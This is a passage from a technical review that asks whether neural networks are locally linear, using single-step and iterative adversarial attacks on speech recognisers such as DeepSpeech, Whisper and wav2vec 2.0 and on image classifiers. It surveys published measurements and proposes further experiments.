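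where log-sum-exp means the logarithm of a sum of exponentials. Both parts bend upwards when the logits are linear, but the minus sign turns the second part over, so the total can bend either way. The tangent test is valid only when the target has a single alignment. That is the case for text at 50 characters per second, where every frame has to supply one character. For other targets, one could read the alignment off the finished adversarial example, as the second version of Carlini and Wagner's attack does, and follow the loss for that alignment alone.

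### One recording and one measure of distance

The plot compares one recording with one adversarial example. This is enough to refute the claim that the loss is always linear out to the attack distance, but not to establish how often the curves cross, or how early. Carlini and Wagner give a 95 per cent interval of −15 to −45 dB for the distortion across their 1,000 attacks, a factor of about 32 in the size of the largest change, so FGSM might do much better on the closest targets than on the one in the plot.

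The measure of distance also affects how fair the comparison is. The horizontal axis shows the Euclidean norm, but the attack limits the maximum norm, which is also the norm FGSM is designed for. FGSM changes every sample by the same amount, so its step has the smallest maximum norm of any change with the same Euclidean length. Suppose that FGSM changes each of 80,000 samples by 10.6 units, for a Euclidean length of 3,000. An adversarial example of the same length that altered only a quarter of the samples would have to change them by about 21 units each. In a comparison at equal maximum norm, FGSM could also change each sample by about 21 units, which would double its Euclidean length.

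A larger step would probably not have made FGSM succeed here, since its curve had already flattened. But if the Euclidean norm is the one that matters, a step along the gradient itself is a more suitable one-gradient attack. If the gradient's entries are normally distributed, the sign step achieves only about 80 per cent of the largest fall in a linear loss possible for a step of the same Euclidean length. It does worse if a few samples have much larger gradients than the rest, which seems plausible for speech with loud and quiet passages. A third line along the gradient would have shown how much of FGSM's failure was due to using the sign instead of the gradient itself.

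The line in this experiment can be drawn only after the attack has found an adversarial example. A straight line connects the recording to every adversarial example, including those that are very hard to find, so a falling loss along that line is weak evidence about the route the attack took, which may have turned many times. The angle between the first gradient and the final change would be more informative, because it measures how much of the successful direction the attacker could have known at the start.

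Carlini and Wagner plotted the loss, whereas Goodfellow and colleagues had plotted the logits of their MNIST network in 2014. Plotting the logits excludes the curvature of the softmax. A nonlinear loss on speech therefore doesn't contradict piecewise linear logits on images.

### Speech, or targets?

Carlini and Wagner present their result as a difference between speech and images. They write that FGSM demonstrates that networks are locally linear in the space of images, but that it fails on speech. However, FGSM has mostly succeeded on images at causing errors of any kind, while on speech it failed to produce a chosen phrase.

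The difference between images and speech largely disappears when the same kind of attack is compared. A single-step attack causes errors on both, but it rarely produces a chosen target on either speech or ImageNet, even though the ImageNet networks have no frequency conversion or LSTM units.

In their talk about the speech attack, Carlini and Wagner said their key finding was that "most results on images hold true on audio", with little modification. The comparison of targeted attacks fits that summary better than it fits the paper's claim about linearity.

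A sentence is also a harder target than an image class. If one step gave the right symbol in 98 per cent of frames, and the frames were independent, the chance of getting all 250 right would be about 0.6 per cent. Real decoding tolerates some errors, because many alignments give the same text, but a few wrong frames can still change the phrase. Carlini and Wagner note that accepting small deviations from the target would have let them use substantially less distortion. A one-step attack could therefore fail on nearly every sentence even if the linear prediction were good for most of the logits.

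### What a fuller test would record

The most useful addition would be a third kind of curve, showing what the CTC loss would be if every logit were linear. For each line, a researcher could measure the slope of every logit at the original recording, extend the logits at those slopes, and calculate the loss from the results. This takes little compute, since two forward passes at nearby points are enough to estimate all 7,000 slopes along a line.

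If the loss calculated this way closely matched the measured loss, the logits would be close enough to linear for this purpose, and the softmax and the sum over alignments would explain why the loss curves. In the toy example, the two losses would match exactly. If they diverged well before the target phrase appeared, the network itself would be non-linear at the attack distance, and the point where they diverged would give a departure scale to compare with that distance.

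The test would need many pairs of recordings and targets, with some targets much closer than others. The targets could include silence as an easy case and text at 50 characters per second as a hard one. For each pair, the results should include the logits of the target's symbols and of the main competing symbols, along with distances in both norms.

Testing whether local linearity is sufficient for a targeted attack requires a different experiment. The attacker would compute the gradient of every logit at the original recording, use these gradients to build a linear approximation of the network, and find the smallest change that makes the approximation output the target phrase. For a five-second recording, this takes up to 7,000 backward passes, comparable to the 5,000 steps of the original attack. If DeepSpeech then transcribed the altered recording as the target phrase, the linear approximation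 would have been sufficient, even though FGSM does not get past its plateau.

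## What makes targeted attacks on speech non-linear

Carlini and Wagner attribute the failure of their one-step attack to DeepSpeech's conversion of sound into frequency features, called mel-frequency cepstral coefficients (MFCC), and to its many rounds of LSTM units. They didn't test either part separately. The CTC loss, which sums over alignments, could also be responsible, and so could the target, because nearly every frame must produce the right symbol.

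### How each cause would bend the loss

The MFCC calculation is linear except where it takes magnitudes and logarithms. *aaeCAPTCHA* (Hossen and Hei, 2022) lists the steps: a Fourier transform splits each frame into frequencies, a filter groups their magnitudes into bands that imitate the human ear, a logarithm compresses the power in each band, and a cosine transform produces the final coefficients.

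Suppose the speech has amplitude s in some band and the attacker adds d in step with it. The logarithm of the power is 2 ln(s + d), and the linear prediction of its rise is 2d/s. With s = 1 and d = 0.03, the prediction is 0.060 and the true rise is 0.059. In a quiet band with s = 0.01, the same d gives a prediction of 6 and a true rise of 2.8. Quiet bands have the steepest slopes, so they can dominate the first gradient even though the linear prediction fails at the smallest d there. This would make a loss fall quickly and then level off, as it did on Carlini and Wagner's FGSM line.

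Liu and Ditzler's *Adversarial Audio Attacks that Evade Temporal Dependency* gives the equations for an LSTM unit. At each frame, the unit multiplies its running memory by a "forget gate" between 0 and 1, then adds new input scaled by a second gate. The gates depend on the sound and on the unit's previous output, so an attacker's change alters both the gates and the values they multiply, and the effects compound. With a forget gate of 0.98, a memory keeps 13 per cent of its strength after 100 frames. Raising the gate to 0.99 in every frame increases this by 23 points to 37 per cent, whereas a linear estimate from the gradient at 0.98 gives an increase of 14 points. In DeepSpeech, such products build up over all 250 frames of a five-second recording.

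The sum over alignments bends the loss the other way. Suppose the target has two alignments, whose losses after a step of length t are 10 − t and 14 − 3t. The first alignment dominates at the start, so the linear prediction of the combined loss at t = 4 is 5.8. The true loss is 2.0, because the second alignment dominates by then. As long as each alignment's loss is linear, summing over alignments can only make the total loss fall faster than predicted. This could help the rival line overtake FGSM, by bringing in an alignment that had little weight in the first gradient, but it can't make the FGSM curve level off.

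The need for many correct frames can make a targeted attack on speech non-linear even when the logits are exactly linear. If a wrong symbol's logit exceeds the target's by 6 in some frame, that frame adds about 6 to the loss for a given alignment. Suppose one step fixes 240 of 250 frames and leaves a gap of 6 in each of the other ten. The loss then stays at about 60, far above the 10 at which DeepSpeech outputs the phrase, because improving the 240 correct frames further barely lowers it.

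This last cause comes from the target rather than the network. An attacker who accepts any error needs to change only about one frame, while an attacker who wants a particular sentence needs to change nearly all of them. Researchers can therefore isolate this cause by keeping the network fixed and varying the target. To isolate the other causes, they have to change the network or its loss.

### Single steps on other recognisers

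A single step can cause errors even in a recurrent network. In *Audio Adversarial Examples for Robust Hybrid CTC/Attention Speech Recognition*, Kürzinger, Chavez Rosas and colleagues (2020) attacked a recogniser with LSTM layers and two outputs, one trained with CTC and one that writes the text piece by piece using attention. They computed gradients at the original input for several overlapping stretches of the transcription, combined them and took one sign step. The word error rate, which counts wrong, missing and extra words as a share of the correct text, rose from 18–23 per cent to 89–92 per cent, depending on the decoding settings.

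This attack added the noise to the features after the logarithm, so it bypassed that source of curvature. Its goal was also easy, because it did not aim for a particular sentence. The attention decoder feeds its own output back in, so one wrong piece of text can cause errors in the pieces that follow.

In *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses for Speech Recognition Systems*, Żelasko, Joshi and colleagues (2021) did aim at sentences, taking single steps towards random target phrases of about the right length. They attacked two recognisers: DeepSpeech 2, which has recurrent layers and a CTC loss, and a Transformer, which has neither. A Transformer uses attention to relate all parts of the recording to one another, without passing memory from frame to frame. The table gives word error rates. The one-step rates are measured against the true text, at a maximum-norm budget of 0.01.

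| Recogniser | No attack, against true text | One step, against true text | One step, against target | Many steps, against target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSpeech 2 | 10.9% | 77.9% | near 100% | 5.1% |
| Transformer | 4.4% | 65.3% | near 100% | 4.0% |

Single steps ruined the transcription, but at each of five budgets from 0.0001 to 0.2 they got almost none of the target's words right. Seven smaller steps did no better. The many-step attack on DeepSpeech 2 began with a limit of 0.01, so target phrases of this kind lay within a distance that the single steps covered.

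The failure of the one-step targeted attack on the Transformer suggests that such an attack can fail without recurrence or the CTC loss. The logarithm could still be a cause, since the Transformer also works from frequency features. The formula that Żelasko and colleagues print for the step has a plus sign, which would raise the target's loss, while their text says the step lowers it. If their code followed the formula, the attack moved away from the target, and its failure is not evidence about linearity. A misprint is more likely, but the doubt matters because this seems to be the only published one-step targeted test on speech besides Carlini and Wagner's.

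### Taking a recogniser apart

The closest thing to a controlled experiment on the components is an ablation study in *Demystifying Limited Adversarial Transferability in Automatic Speech Recognition Systems*. Abdullah, Karlekar and colleagues removed or changed one part of a speech recogniser at a time to find out why targeted examples made on one recogniser almost never work on another. They built a small recogniser for the spoken digits one to nine, with MFCC features, a simple recurrent layer and one character per frame as output. For each variant, they trained five copies with identical settings, made targeted examples on each copy and tested them on the other four.

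| Change to the recogniser | Targeted examples that transferred |
|---|---|
| None | 42% |
| Trainable layers replace MFCC | 60% |
| A convolutional layer replaces the recurrent layer | 88% |
| One label for the whole recording | 99% |
| 30 possible words instead of 9 | 19% |
| Four digits per recording instead of one | 4% |

Both factors Carlini and Wagner suspected made a difference, recurrence much more than MFCC. But the largest gain came from targeting one label instead of a character in every frame, and the largest drop came from targeting four digits instead of one. Multiplying the transfer rates of the individual digits roughly accounts for that drop, without the network becoming any less linear. If each digit transfers 42 per cent of the time, independently of the rest, all four transfer 3 per cent of the time.

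Transfer measures linearity only indirectly, however. High curvature might give each copy of a network different gradients, which would hurt transfer, but copies can also differ for other reasons. Abdullah and colleagues explain the MFCC result by smoothness. They think the fixed filters remove fine detail and give the recogniser smoother decision boundaries, which is nearly the opposite of Carlini and Wagner's complaint. As evidence, they report that transfer stayed level with MFCC but fell from 65 to 57 per cent without it as the attack ran from 50 to 500 steps, a sign that the attack was overfitting to one copy.

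The small networks are also a limitation. On DeepSpeech itself, transfer was zero whatever they removed. They also trained full-size convolutional recognisers with no recurrent layer on 1,000 hours of speech, and no targeted examples transferred between these recognisers. Recurrence therefore can't be the whole explanation, even for transfer.

### Recognisers without recurrence or CTC

Later recognisers allow a rougher comparison, because many lack one or more of the suspect parts. In *Recent improvements of ASR models in the face of adversarial attacks*, Olivier and Raj (2022) ran the same 5,000-step targeted attack on recognisers that differ in whether they use LSTM units and whether they decode with CTC. They also included wav2vec 2.0, which learns its own features from the raw waveform and so has no fixed logarithm. The table gives the signal-to-noise ratio between the speech and the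 attacker's noise. Higher values mean quieter noise, and 20 dB is a factor of ten in amplitude.

| Recogniser | Recurrent | CTC decoding | Success | Signal-to-noise ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM encoder-decoder | Yes | No | 66% | 14 dB |
| LSTM encoder | Yes | Yes | 91% | 23 dB |
| Transformer encoder-decoder | No | No | 100% | 37 dB |
| Transformer encoder | No | Yes | 100% | 40 dB |
| wav2vec 2.0, base model | No | Yes | 100% | 35 dB |

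Attacks on the LSTM recognisers needed noise 7 to 14 times as strong as attacks on the matching Transformers, and even then they sometimes failed. Attacks needed quieter noise when the recogniser used CTC decoding, so the sum over alignments doesn't seem to make attacks harder. wav2vec 2.0 has no fixed logarithm, but it was no easier to attack than the Transformers.

When the attack only had to cause some error, the order reversed, and the LSTM recognisers were easier to fool than the Transformers. Olivier and Raj find this hard to explain. Recurrence may make the output both steep and strongly curved, so that small changes to the input easily cause errors but are hard to direct towards a chosen transcript. That would support Carlini and Wagner's suspicion about the LSTM units, but nobody has measured the curvature to check.

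Newer results agree about recurrence but make the role of other factors less clear. In *Precision-Varying Prediction (PVP)*, Pizarro, Narasimhan and colleagues (2026) ran 4,000-step targeted attacks on four recognisers, and nearly all succeeded. In the standard 32-bit versions, the recurrent model needed the loudest noise, with a signal-to-noise ratio of 13 dB, compared with 19 dB for a wav2vec 2.0 model with CTC, 26 dB for Whisper and 28 dB for a Transformer. (These figures average the ratio over short segments, so they aren't comparable with those in the table.) The wav2vec 2.0 model has neither recurrence nor a fixed logarithm, yet it took about three times as much noise as the Transformer. The models also differ in size and training data, and *Hear No Evil* (2022) reports that the mix of training tasks affects how well a recogniser resists targeted attacks.

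OpenAI's Whisper is a Transformer encoder-decoder with no recurrence and no CTC loss. In *There is more than one kind of robustness*, Olivier and Raj (2022) tried to make nine versions of it output "OK Google, browse to evil.com", using up to 2,000 steps on each of 17 recordings. Success rates ranged from 53 to 100 per cent, with average signal-to-noise ratios of 27 to 41 dB. The ordinary attack was less effective because the first token (a word or piece of a word) was especially hard to change to the target, so they doubled its weight in the loss. *GhostPrefix* (2026), which attacks 13 recognisers with short sounds placed before the speech, still gives Whisper's first token extra weight for the same reason.

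So researchers still use many steps for targeted attacks on speech models without LSTM units or CTC, but that doesn't prove the attacks need so many. None of these studies seems to have tried a single targeted step on wav2vec 2.0 or Whisper, and even the untargeted attacks on these models used 100 or 200 steps.

### Changing only the target

*Watch What You Pretrain For* tests its idea that more specific targets transfer worse by attacking a CIFAR-10 image classifier, which has no sound features, recurrence or alignments. Each attack had to control the classifier's k most probable answers, in order. As k grew, with nothing else changed, success stayed above 95 per cent on the attacked network, but on another network it fell from over 30 per cent for k = 1 to about 10 per cent.

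In the speech version of the test, the attacker only had to add the word "But" to the start of the transcription, a smaller change than usual. These examples transferred between small recognisers 18 per cent of the time. An earlier study of whole-sentence targets found 0 per cent transfer, but it used different recognisers, so this comparison is less exact.

The same paper also shows why transfer is a poor guide to a recogniser's architecture. Targeted examples transferred fairly well between wav2vec 2.0 models pretrained on unlabelled speech, but barely transferred between models of the same design without that pretraining. If the design alone determined how linear the networks were, and linearity determined transfer, transfer should have been similar in both groups.

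Whisper fits the pattern. Making it transcribe nothing is easy because an attacker only has to force one token, the marker that ends the text. Earlier work did this with a single snippet of sound placed before almost any recording. *Whisper Smarter, not Harder* (2025) builds on that work and finds that the snippet can be quieter on smaller models and keep most of its effect. Carlini and Wagner had also found it much easier to make DeepSpeech transcribe nothing than to make it transcribe a chosen phrase.

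Exact target sentences are hard to reach and easily disrupted because every word must be right. Pizarro and colleagues ran finished adversarial examples for their 32-bit wav2vec 2.0 model in a coarser 16-bit format. This small disturbance made the model get 26 per cent of the target words wrong, which was enough to spoil 83 per cent of the target sentences.

### Which cause the evidence favours

The difficulty of the target is the best-supported explanation for why single steps fail to produce a chosen phrase. Single steps miss their targets on a Transformer as well as on recurrent recognisers, and they usually miss on ImageNet too. An easier target helps even when the network stays the same. The evidence is fairly strong, although much of it concerns transfer or distance rather than single steps.

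Recurrence has the second-strongest support as a cause of the non-linearity. It had a large effect in the ablations, and recurrent recognisers needed the most noise in both comparisons of architectures, so it probably adds curvature to DeepSpeech. The evidence that the logarithm contributes is weak, because removing MFCC improved transfer only modestly and recognisers without it were no easier to attack. The sum over alignments has the least support, since it bends the loss in the wrong direction to explain the plateau.

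A step can fail because the target is demanding, even if the logits have no curvature, so this ranking doesn't settle how linear speech recognisers are, and researchers still disagree about it. *TransferBreaker* (2026) assumes that first-order effects dominate in speech recognisers when the noise is 27 dB below the speech, citing earlier work and the small size of the noise. But the noise in many targeted examples for Whisper is quieter than that, and those examples took up to 2,000 steps to find. Nobody appears to have compared a speech recogniser's logits with their linear predictions along an attack's path, or even repeated Carlini and Wagner's interpolation test.

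## Measuring linearity along lines in image networks

Image researchers have made several of the measurements that are still missing for speech networks. Like Carlini and Wagner, they start at an ordinary input, move away from it in a straight line and record how the network responds. The results below come from networks trained without adversarial examples.

### Finding every region on a line

A plot of the logits at a few hundred points on a line can miss changes between those points. In *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, Matthew Sotoudeh and Aditya Thakur avoid this with ExactLine, an algorithm that finds every point where a line crosses from one linear region of a ReLU network into another. The logits change at a constant rate between neighbouring crossings, so their values at the crossings determine their values everywhere on the line.

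ExactLine works through the network one layer at a time. Multiplying by weights and adding constants turns a straight segment into another straight segment, so these steps create no crossings. A ReLU layer creates a crossing wherever a unit's weighted sum passes through zero. If the sum is q at the start of the segment and r at the end, it reaches zero a fraction q/(q − r) of the way along. A fraction outside 0 to 1 means the unit doesn't switch between on and off within this segment.

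Sotoudeh and Thakur illustrate this with a toy network that uses a person's age and income (in thousands of dollars) to assess loans. The line runs from age 20 and income 30 to age 30 and income 50. One unit computes −1.7 × age + income + 3, which rises from −1 to 2, so the unit switches on a third of the way along. The other computes 2 × age − 1.3 × income + 3, which falls from 4 to −2, so it switches off two thirds of the way along. These two switches divide the line into three linear pieces.

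We can add a second layer with one ReLU unit that subtracts the second output from the first. Both outputs are straight-line functions within each piece, so the same rule applies to each piece separately. The difference is −4 at the start, −2 after one third, 1 after two thirds and 2 at the end. It crosses zero only in the middle piece, five ninths of the way along the whole line, which splits that piece in two and gives the line four pieces.

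The number of pieces could multiply at every layer, but most units never change state along a given line. ExactLine often takes only seconds on networks with more than 60,000 units, but it takes over an hour on large ImageNet networks because of their max-pooling layers.

The exact method sometimes finds behaviour that sampling misses. In a network that advises aircraft how to avoid collisions, a plot of sampled points showed only "weak left" along a stretch where ExactLine also found a section of "strong left", with "weak left" on both sides. This pattern could not occur if the network's outputs were linear along the line.

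### Many regions and a changing gradient

Sotoudeh and Thakur then used ExactLine to test the 2014 explanation of adversarial examples. They drew a line from each image to a version that FGSM had altered enough to change the network's answer, and compared that line with one of the same length in a random direction. If an image and its adversarial example lay in the same linear region, the line between them would have only one piece.

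For one CIFAR-10 photograph of a bird, which the network classified as a cat after the attack, the FGSM line had about 213 pieces per unit of distance and the random line had 129. The table gives the ratio of pieces on the FGSM line to pieces on the random line.

| Data | Median ratio | Middle half of the ratios |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.36 | 0.99 to 1.76 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.78 | 1.60 to 2.02 |

A line in the FGSM direction therefore usually crosses more regions than a random line, although on MNIST the random line crossed at least as many about a quarter of the time.

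These results refute the claim that an image and its adversarial example share a region. Goodfellow and colleagues' linear explanation, however, requires only near-linearity, which can hold across thousands of regions. Sotoudeh and Thakur write that the results "falsify the fundamental assumption" behind that explanation, but they also concede that the one-region assumption is stronger than necessary.

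Another of their experiments suggests that the number of regions doesn't reliably indicate how much the gradient varies. Integrated gradients, a method for finding which pixels influenced an answer, averages the gradient along the line from a black image to a photograph. On three CIFAR-10 networks, these lines crossed an average of about 2,600, 3,600 and 14,100 regions. But evaluating the gradient at an average of only 137, 150 and 269 evenly spaced points was enough to come within 5 per cent of the exact result. These averages exclude images that needed more than 1,000 points. The differences in gradient between neighbouring regions must be small or largely cancel out.

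To test near-linearity, Sotoudeh and Thakur compared the gradient at the original image with the gradient in every region along the FGSM line, giving more weight to regions that contain more of the line. The average difference was over 250 per cent, which is strong evidence that the gradient isn't steady. They also conclude that the tangent at the original image approximates the network poorly, but this doesn't follow for outputs on the line, because changes in those outputs depend only on the gradient's component along the line.

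For example, suppose the gradient of a CIFAR-10 network changes by 2.5 times its original length, in a random direction among the 3,072 input values. The component of this change along the line is typically 2.5/√3,072, or 0.045, times the gradient's original length. If the gradient's entries follow a bell curve, the slope along an FGSM line starts at about 0.8 times that length, so the slope changes by only about 6 per cent. The same 250 per cent change in the gradient would reverse the slope if it pointed directly backwards along the line.

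ExactLine could have distinguished them, because it gives the exact logits at every crossing, which can be compared with the linear prediction. Sotoudeh and Thakur don't report that comparison.

### How far the linear prediction holds

In *How Local Is Local Enough?*, Jakub Szymkowiak and colleagues compare the linear prediction with the true response for image encoders, which are networks that turn an image into a list of numbers called an embedding. In a classifier, a final linear layer computes the logits from the embedding. Each of the 2,048 numbers in ResNet-50's embedding has its own gradient. Together these gradients form the Jacobian, which gives the linear prediction of how the embedding will move when the image changes.

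Two quantities measure how good the prediction is:

size ratio = (mean squared length of the actual move) / (mean squared length of the predicted move)

cosine = the cosine of the angle between the actual and predicted moves, averaged over directions

The size ratio and the cosine both equal 1 if the prediction is exact. Measuring them separately matters because an embedding can move the right distance in the wrong direction. For a tolerance of 10 per cent, the departure scale is the smallest change at which the size ratio leaves the range from 0.9 to 1.11 or the cosine falls below 0.9. Since the size ratio uses squared lengths, this range allows an error of about 5 per cent in length.

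Szymkowiak and colleagues give distances in grey levels. A distance of one grey level is a root-mean-square change of 1 in the pixel values, on the 0-to-255 scale.

They measured seven encoders on 1,000 ImageNet photographs, moving each photograph in 2,048 random directions by amounts from 0.0066 to 66 grey levels. They had first tested the procedure on artificial encoders with known departure scales, and it recovered those scales to within 2 per cent. The table gives median departure scales in grey levels. The last column is for the most sensitive direction, the one where the Jacobian predicts the largest change in the encoder's output.

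| Encoder | Training data | Random directions, 10% tolerance | Random directions, 50% tolerance | Most sensitive direction, 10% tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Labelled images | 0.15 | 0.82 | 0.007 or less |
| ConvNeXt-T | Labelled images | 0.12 | 0.40 | 0.027 |
| ViT-S/16 | Labelled images | 0.16 | 0.70 | 0.007 or less |
| DINOv2 | Unlabelled images | 0.31 | 1.23 | 0.035 |
| ConvNeXt-V2-T | Unlabelled images | 0.15 | 0.74 | 0.013 |
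| CLIP | Images with text | 0.05 | 0.17 | 0.007 or less |
| SigLIP 2 | Images with text | 0.17 | 0.60 | 0.007 or less |

These distances are tiny. Rounding pixel values to whole numbers, as an ordinary image file does, changes an image by about 0.29 grey levels. In six of the seven encoders, that is more than the median departure scale in random directions at 10 per cent tolerance. The distances are hardly larger for changes that vary gradually across the image. Szymkowiak and colleagues tested such changes in three encoders and found median departure scales between 0.07 and 0.40 grey levels.

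The Jacobian's linear prediction fails soonest in the directions that look most useful to an attacker. In the most sensitive direction, it predicts that the embedding will move about 130 to 220 times as far as in a random direction. But after the image changes by about one grey level, the embedding has typically moved less than a fifth of the predicted distance.

In random directions, the embedding first moves farther than predicted and only later falls short. In the four encoders that Szymkowiak and colleagues examined more closely, it fell short because it kept changing direction, even though it moved faster than at the start throughout the larger changes to the image. In the three trained on labelled images, the cosine between its current and starting directions of movement had fallen below 0.5 by the time the image had changed by about 0.36 grey levels.

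The Jacobian also misses directions that become important later. ResNet-50 has 150,528 input values and only 2,048 embedding values, so the Jacobian predicts no movement in at least 98.6 per cent of the input dimensions. But for most images, a change of around one grey level in these directions moves the embedding about as far as the Jacobian predicts for a random direction. An attacker who uses only the starting gradients has no reason to try these directions. Iterative attacks can find them by computing new gradients along the way, which may be part of their advantage.

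### Training shortens the linear range

The theorems about random networks predict near-linearity over fairly long distances. Measurements on untrained image networks partly agree. In random directions, the median departure scale was 13.2 grey levels for an untrained ConvNeXt-T and 6.9 for an untrained ViT-S/16. Training reduced these figures to 0.12 and 0.16. But for ResNet-50 the scale was only 0.26 before training and 0.15 after.

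The theorems concern steps along the gradient, so the most sensitive direction gives a closer comparison. Along that direction, training reduced the departure scale from 0.59 to 0.027 grey levels for ConvNeXt-T, and from about 1.3 to 0.007 or less for ViT-S/16. Near-linearity in a random network is therefore weak evidence that a trained one is nearly linear.

Much of the change happens early in training. Szymkowiak and colleagues trained another ConvNeXt-T for 128 passes through ImageNet and measured it along the way. Its departure scale in random directions stayed above 13 grey levels for the first third of the first pass, fell to 1.4 by the end of that pass, and finished at 0.17.

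The departure scale also depends on what the network learns. A ResNet-18 that memorised randomly shuffled CIFAR-10 labels had a departure scale 2.5 times as long as one trained on the true labels. Both networks fit their training data, so fitting the data can't by itself explain the shorter scale. Retraining pretrained ImageNet encoders on shuffled labels had a less consistent effect. The departure scale stayed the same for ResNet-50, roughly doubled for ConvNeXt-T and grew fivefold for ViT-S/16.

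### A gradient-sign step without softmax curvature

We can learn little about attacks from random directions, so Szymkowiak and colleagues also tested steps from two published methods. One is ODIN, which detects images unlike those a network was trained on. It takes a single step along the sign of the gradient to raise the probability of the network's current answer. This step is targeted FGSM with the current answer as the target.

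The step changes every pixel value by 0.357 on the 0-to-255 scale. For the median image, the actual change in the score was only 31 to 64 per cent of the linear prediction, depending on the classifier and the set of images. But the score moved in the predicted direction for at least 97.8 per cent of images.

ODIN divides the logits by 1,000 before the softmax, which makes the logarithm of the highest probability almost exactly linear in the logits, so nearly all of the shortfall comes from the encoder. Linear logits with a curved softmax could have produced the crossing in Carlini and Wagner's speech plot, but they can't explain this result on images.

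### Why DeepFool's first step usually fails

The other method is DeepFool, the untargeted attack that recalculates the linear distance after every step. Each step goes past the nearest predicted boundary, by 2 per cent in this test, and the attack stops when the network's classification changes.

If the logits were linear, the first step would always succeed. On four ImageNet classifiers, it changed the answer for only 8.5 to 39.4 per cent of images. The linear prediction was much more accurate than these success rates suggest. For the median image, the gap between the two logits changed by 66 to 94 per cent of the predicted amount.

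DeepFool's first step is meant to close 102 per cent of the gap, so even a modest shortfall makes it fail: the true change must be at least about 98 per cent of the predicted one. If the true class leads by 2, a step that achieves 94 per cent of the predicted change still leaves that class ahead by about 0.08.

To see how repeated steps fix this, suppose the true class's lead after a move of length t is 2 − 2t + 0.3t². The slope at the start is −2, so the linear prediction puts the boundary at t = 1. Each step below goes 2 per cent past the boundary predicted from the current slope.

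| Steps taken | Total distance | True class's lead |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2 |
| 1 | 1.020 | 0.272 |
| 2 | 1.220 | 0.007 |
| 3 | 1.225 | −0.0001 |

The first step achieves about 85 per cent of the predicted change and does not reach the boundary. The later steps are much shorter, so the curvature has less effect on them, and the third crosses the boundary. But a single step of length 1.25 would also have worked, so an attacker who only wants an error can often make up for a poor prediction by stepping farther.

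The departure scale helps explain which first steps fail. The median first step was only 0.06 to 0.13 grey levels long, but the median departure scale along it was at most 0.04. Steps longer than the departure scale changed the answer for at most 6 per cent of images on three classifiers and 25.5 per cent on ConvNeXt-T, while shorter steps changed it for 57 to 90 per cent. Shorter steps could still fail because a tolerance of 10 per cent in squared length allows a shortfall of about 5 per cent in length, which is more than DeepFool's margin.

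DeepFool also needed more steps where the linear range was short. It took a median of one step when the first step was no longer than the departure scale, and three or four when the first step was more than ten times that scale. In an untargeted attack, recomputing the gradient a few times is therefore enough to correct the first prediction, even well outside the linear range.

### How the boundary bends

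DeepFool searches for one point on the boundary. In *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026) examined the boundary's shape in many directions around an image. They used an untargeted attack to find the shortest change that fools a network, then repeatedly searched for the shortest such change at right angles to all the earlier ones.

They found 50 such directions for each of 100 CIFAR-10 images. The distance to the boundary increased slowly from one direction to the next. On an ordinarily trained ResNet-50, a change of Euclidean length 0.25 reduced accuracy to 1.9 per cent in the closest direction and to 10.5 per cent in the tenth. At length 0.5, accuracy was zero in each of the first ten directions.

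Paiton and colleagues also sampled random combinations of the directions they had found. The boundary was close in these directions too, and the distance to it usually varied smoothly. Like the 2014 logit plot by Goodfellow and colleagues, these results suggest that adversarial examples fill broad, continuous areas rather than small, isolated pockets.

But broad areas of adversarial examples don't require linear logits, and the 50 directions are hard to reconcile with linear logits. A linear classifier with ten classes has nine flat boundaries between the true class and the others. The shortest route to a flat boundary is perpendicular to it, so any direction at right angles to that route runs parallel to the boundary and never reaches it. An exact search could therefore find at most nine directions before it could no longer reach any boundary.

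The real search was approximate, so after a small error in one direction, a later direction could still reach the same boundary, but only much farther away. If the first direction is off by 10 degrees, the best direction at right angles to it meets the same flat boundary at almost six times the shortest distance. The slow increase in distance therefore suggests that the boundaries bend.

A boundary that curves around the image can be reached in more directions than a flat one. Suppose the boundary follows a circle of radius 3D that encloses the image, and its nearest point is at distance D from the image. Moving at right angles to the shortest route then reaches the boundary after √5 × D, or about 2.2D. Moving in that direction would never reach a flat boundary.

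Paiton and colleagues also measured curvature directly at boundary points near 50 of the images. Because curvature depends on second derivatives, they used networks with ELU units, a smooth alternative to ReLU. At every point they examined, the boundary curved towards the image in some directions and away from it in others. In the ordinarily trained network, the average curvature tended to be away from the image.

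The boundary curved more in the directions the attack found than in random ones. This may explain why the boundaries looked nearly straight in the earlier CIFAR-10 plots, which showed a gradient direction against a random one. A boundary that looks straight in such a plot can still curve strongly in other directions that an attacker could use.

The 50 closest directions led to some of the nine wrong classes more often than others, so a targeted attack may have to reach a class that few of these directions lead to.

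### Paths to a targeted adversarial example

Vrabel, Shem-Ur and colleagues (2025), in *Input Space Mode Connectivity in Deep Neural Networks*, used targeted attacks but drew their lines between different photographs. In one example, they altered a photograph of a revolver until GoogLeNet, an ImageNet classifier, labeled it a golf ball. They then measured the loss for the golf-ball label along the straight line from a real photograph of a golf ball to the altered revolver photograph.

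The loss was low at both ends and high in between. Vrabel and colleagues repeated the test on 5,000 pairs of this kind and compared them with 5,000 pairs of real photographs from the same class.

| The two ends of the line | Median peak loss | Median rise above the higher end |
|---|---|---|
| Two real photographs | 1.79 | 0.47 |
| A real photograph and a targeted adversarial example | 5.99 | 5.30 |

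At a peak loss of 5.99, the probability of the shared class falls to about 0.25 per cent, compared with 17 per cent at a peak of 1.79. If the logits were linear along these lines, the cross-entropy loss would be convex and could never rise above the larger of its values at the two ends, so these peaks mean that the logits must be non-linear.

A curved path can avoid the high loss. Vrabel and colleagues adjusted the highest-loss point on the line to lower its golf-ball loss, moving it only at right angles to the line and penalising large changes. They joined the adjusted point to both ends with straight lines. Between two real photographs, one detour was usually enough to keep the loss very low. The path to the adversarial example still had smaller peaks on both halves, which they removed by repeating the procedure on each half.

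These results fit the earlier finding by Fawzi and colleagues that the region of a class is connected but not convex. They are weaker evidence about the 2014 explanation, because a line between two different photographs is far longer than the distance an attack moves an image. Carlini and Wagner's test would instead follow the line from the original revolver image to its altered version. We can't tell from the high loss on the line from the golf ball how much of the revolver's alteration an attacker could have predicted from the first gradient.

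Vrabel and colleagues also used the shape of these loss curves to detect untargeted attacks on CIFAR-10. Their detector was right 93.7 per cent of the time for Carlini and Wagner's attack but only 69.8 per cent for FGSM. They suggest that FGSM only moves an image away from its true class, while Carlini and Wagner's attack also lowers the loss for a particular wrong class, which produces a more distinct peak.

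### Targeted distances on the same scale

The table sets these measurements against the four meanings of "locally linear".

| Claim | Result in ordinarily trained networks | How the researchers chose the direction |
|---|---|---|
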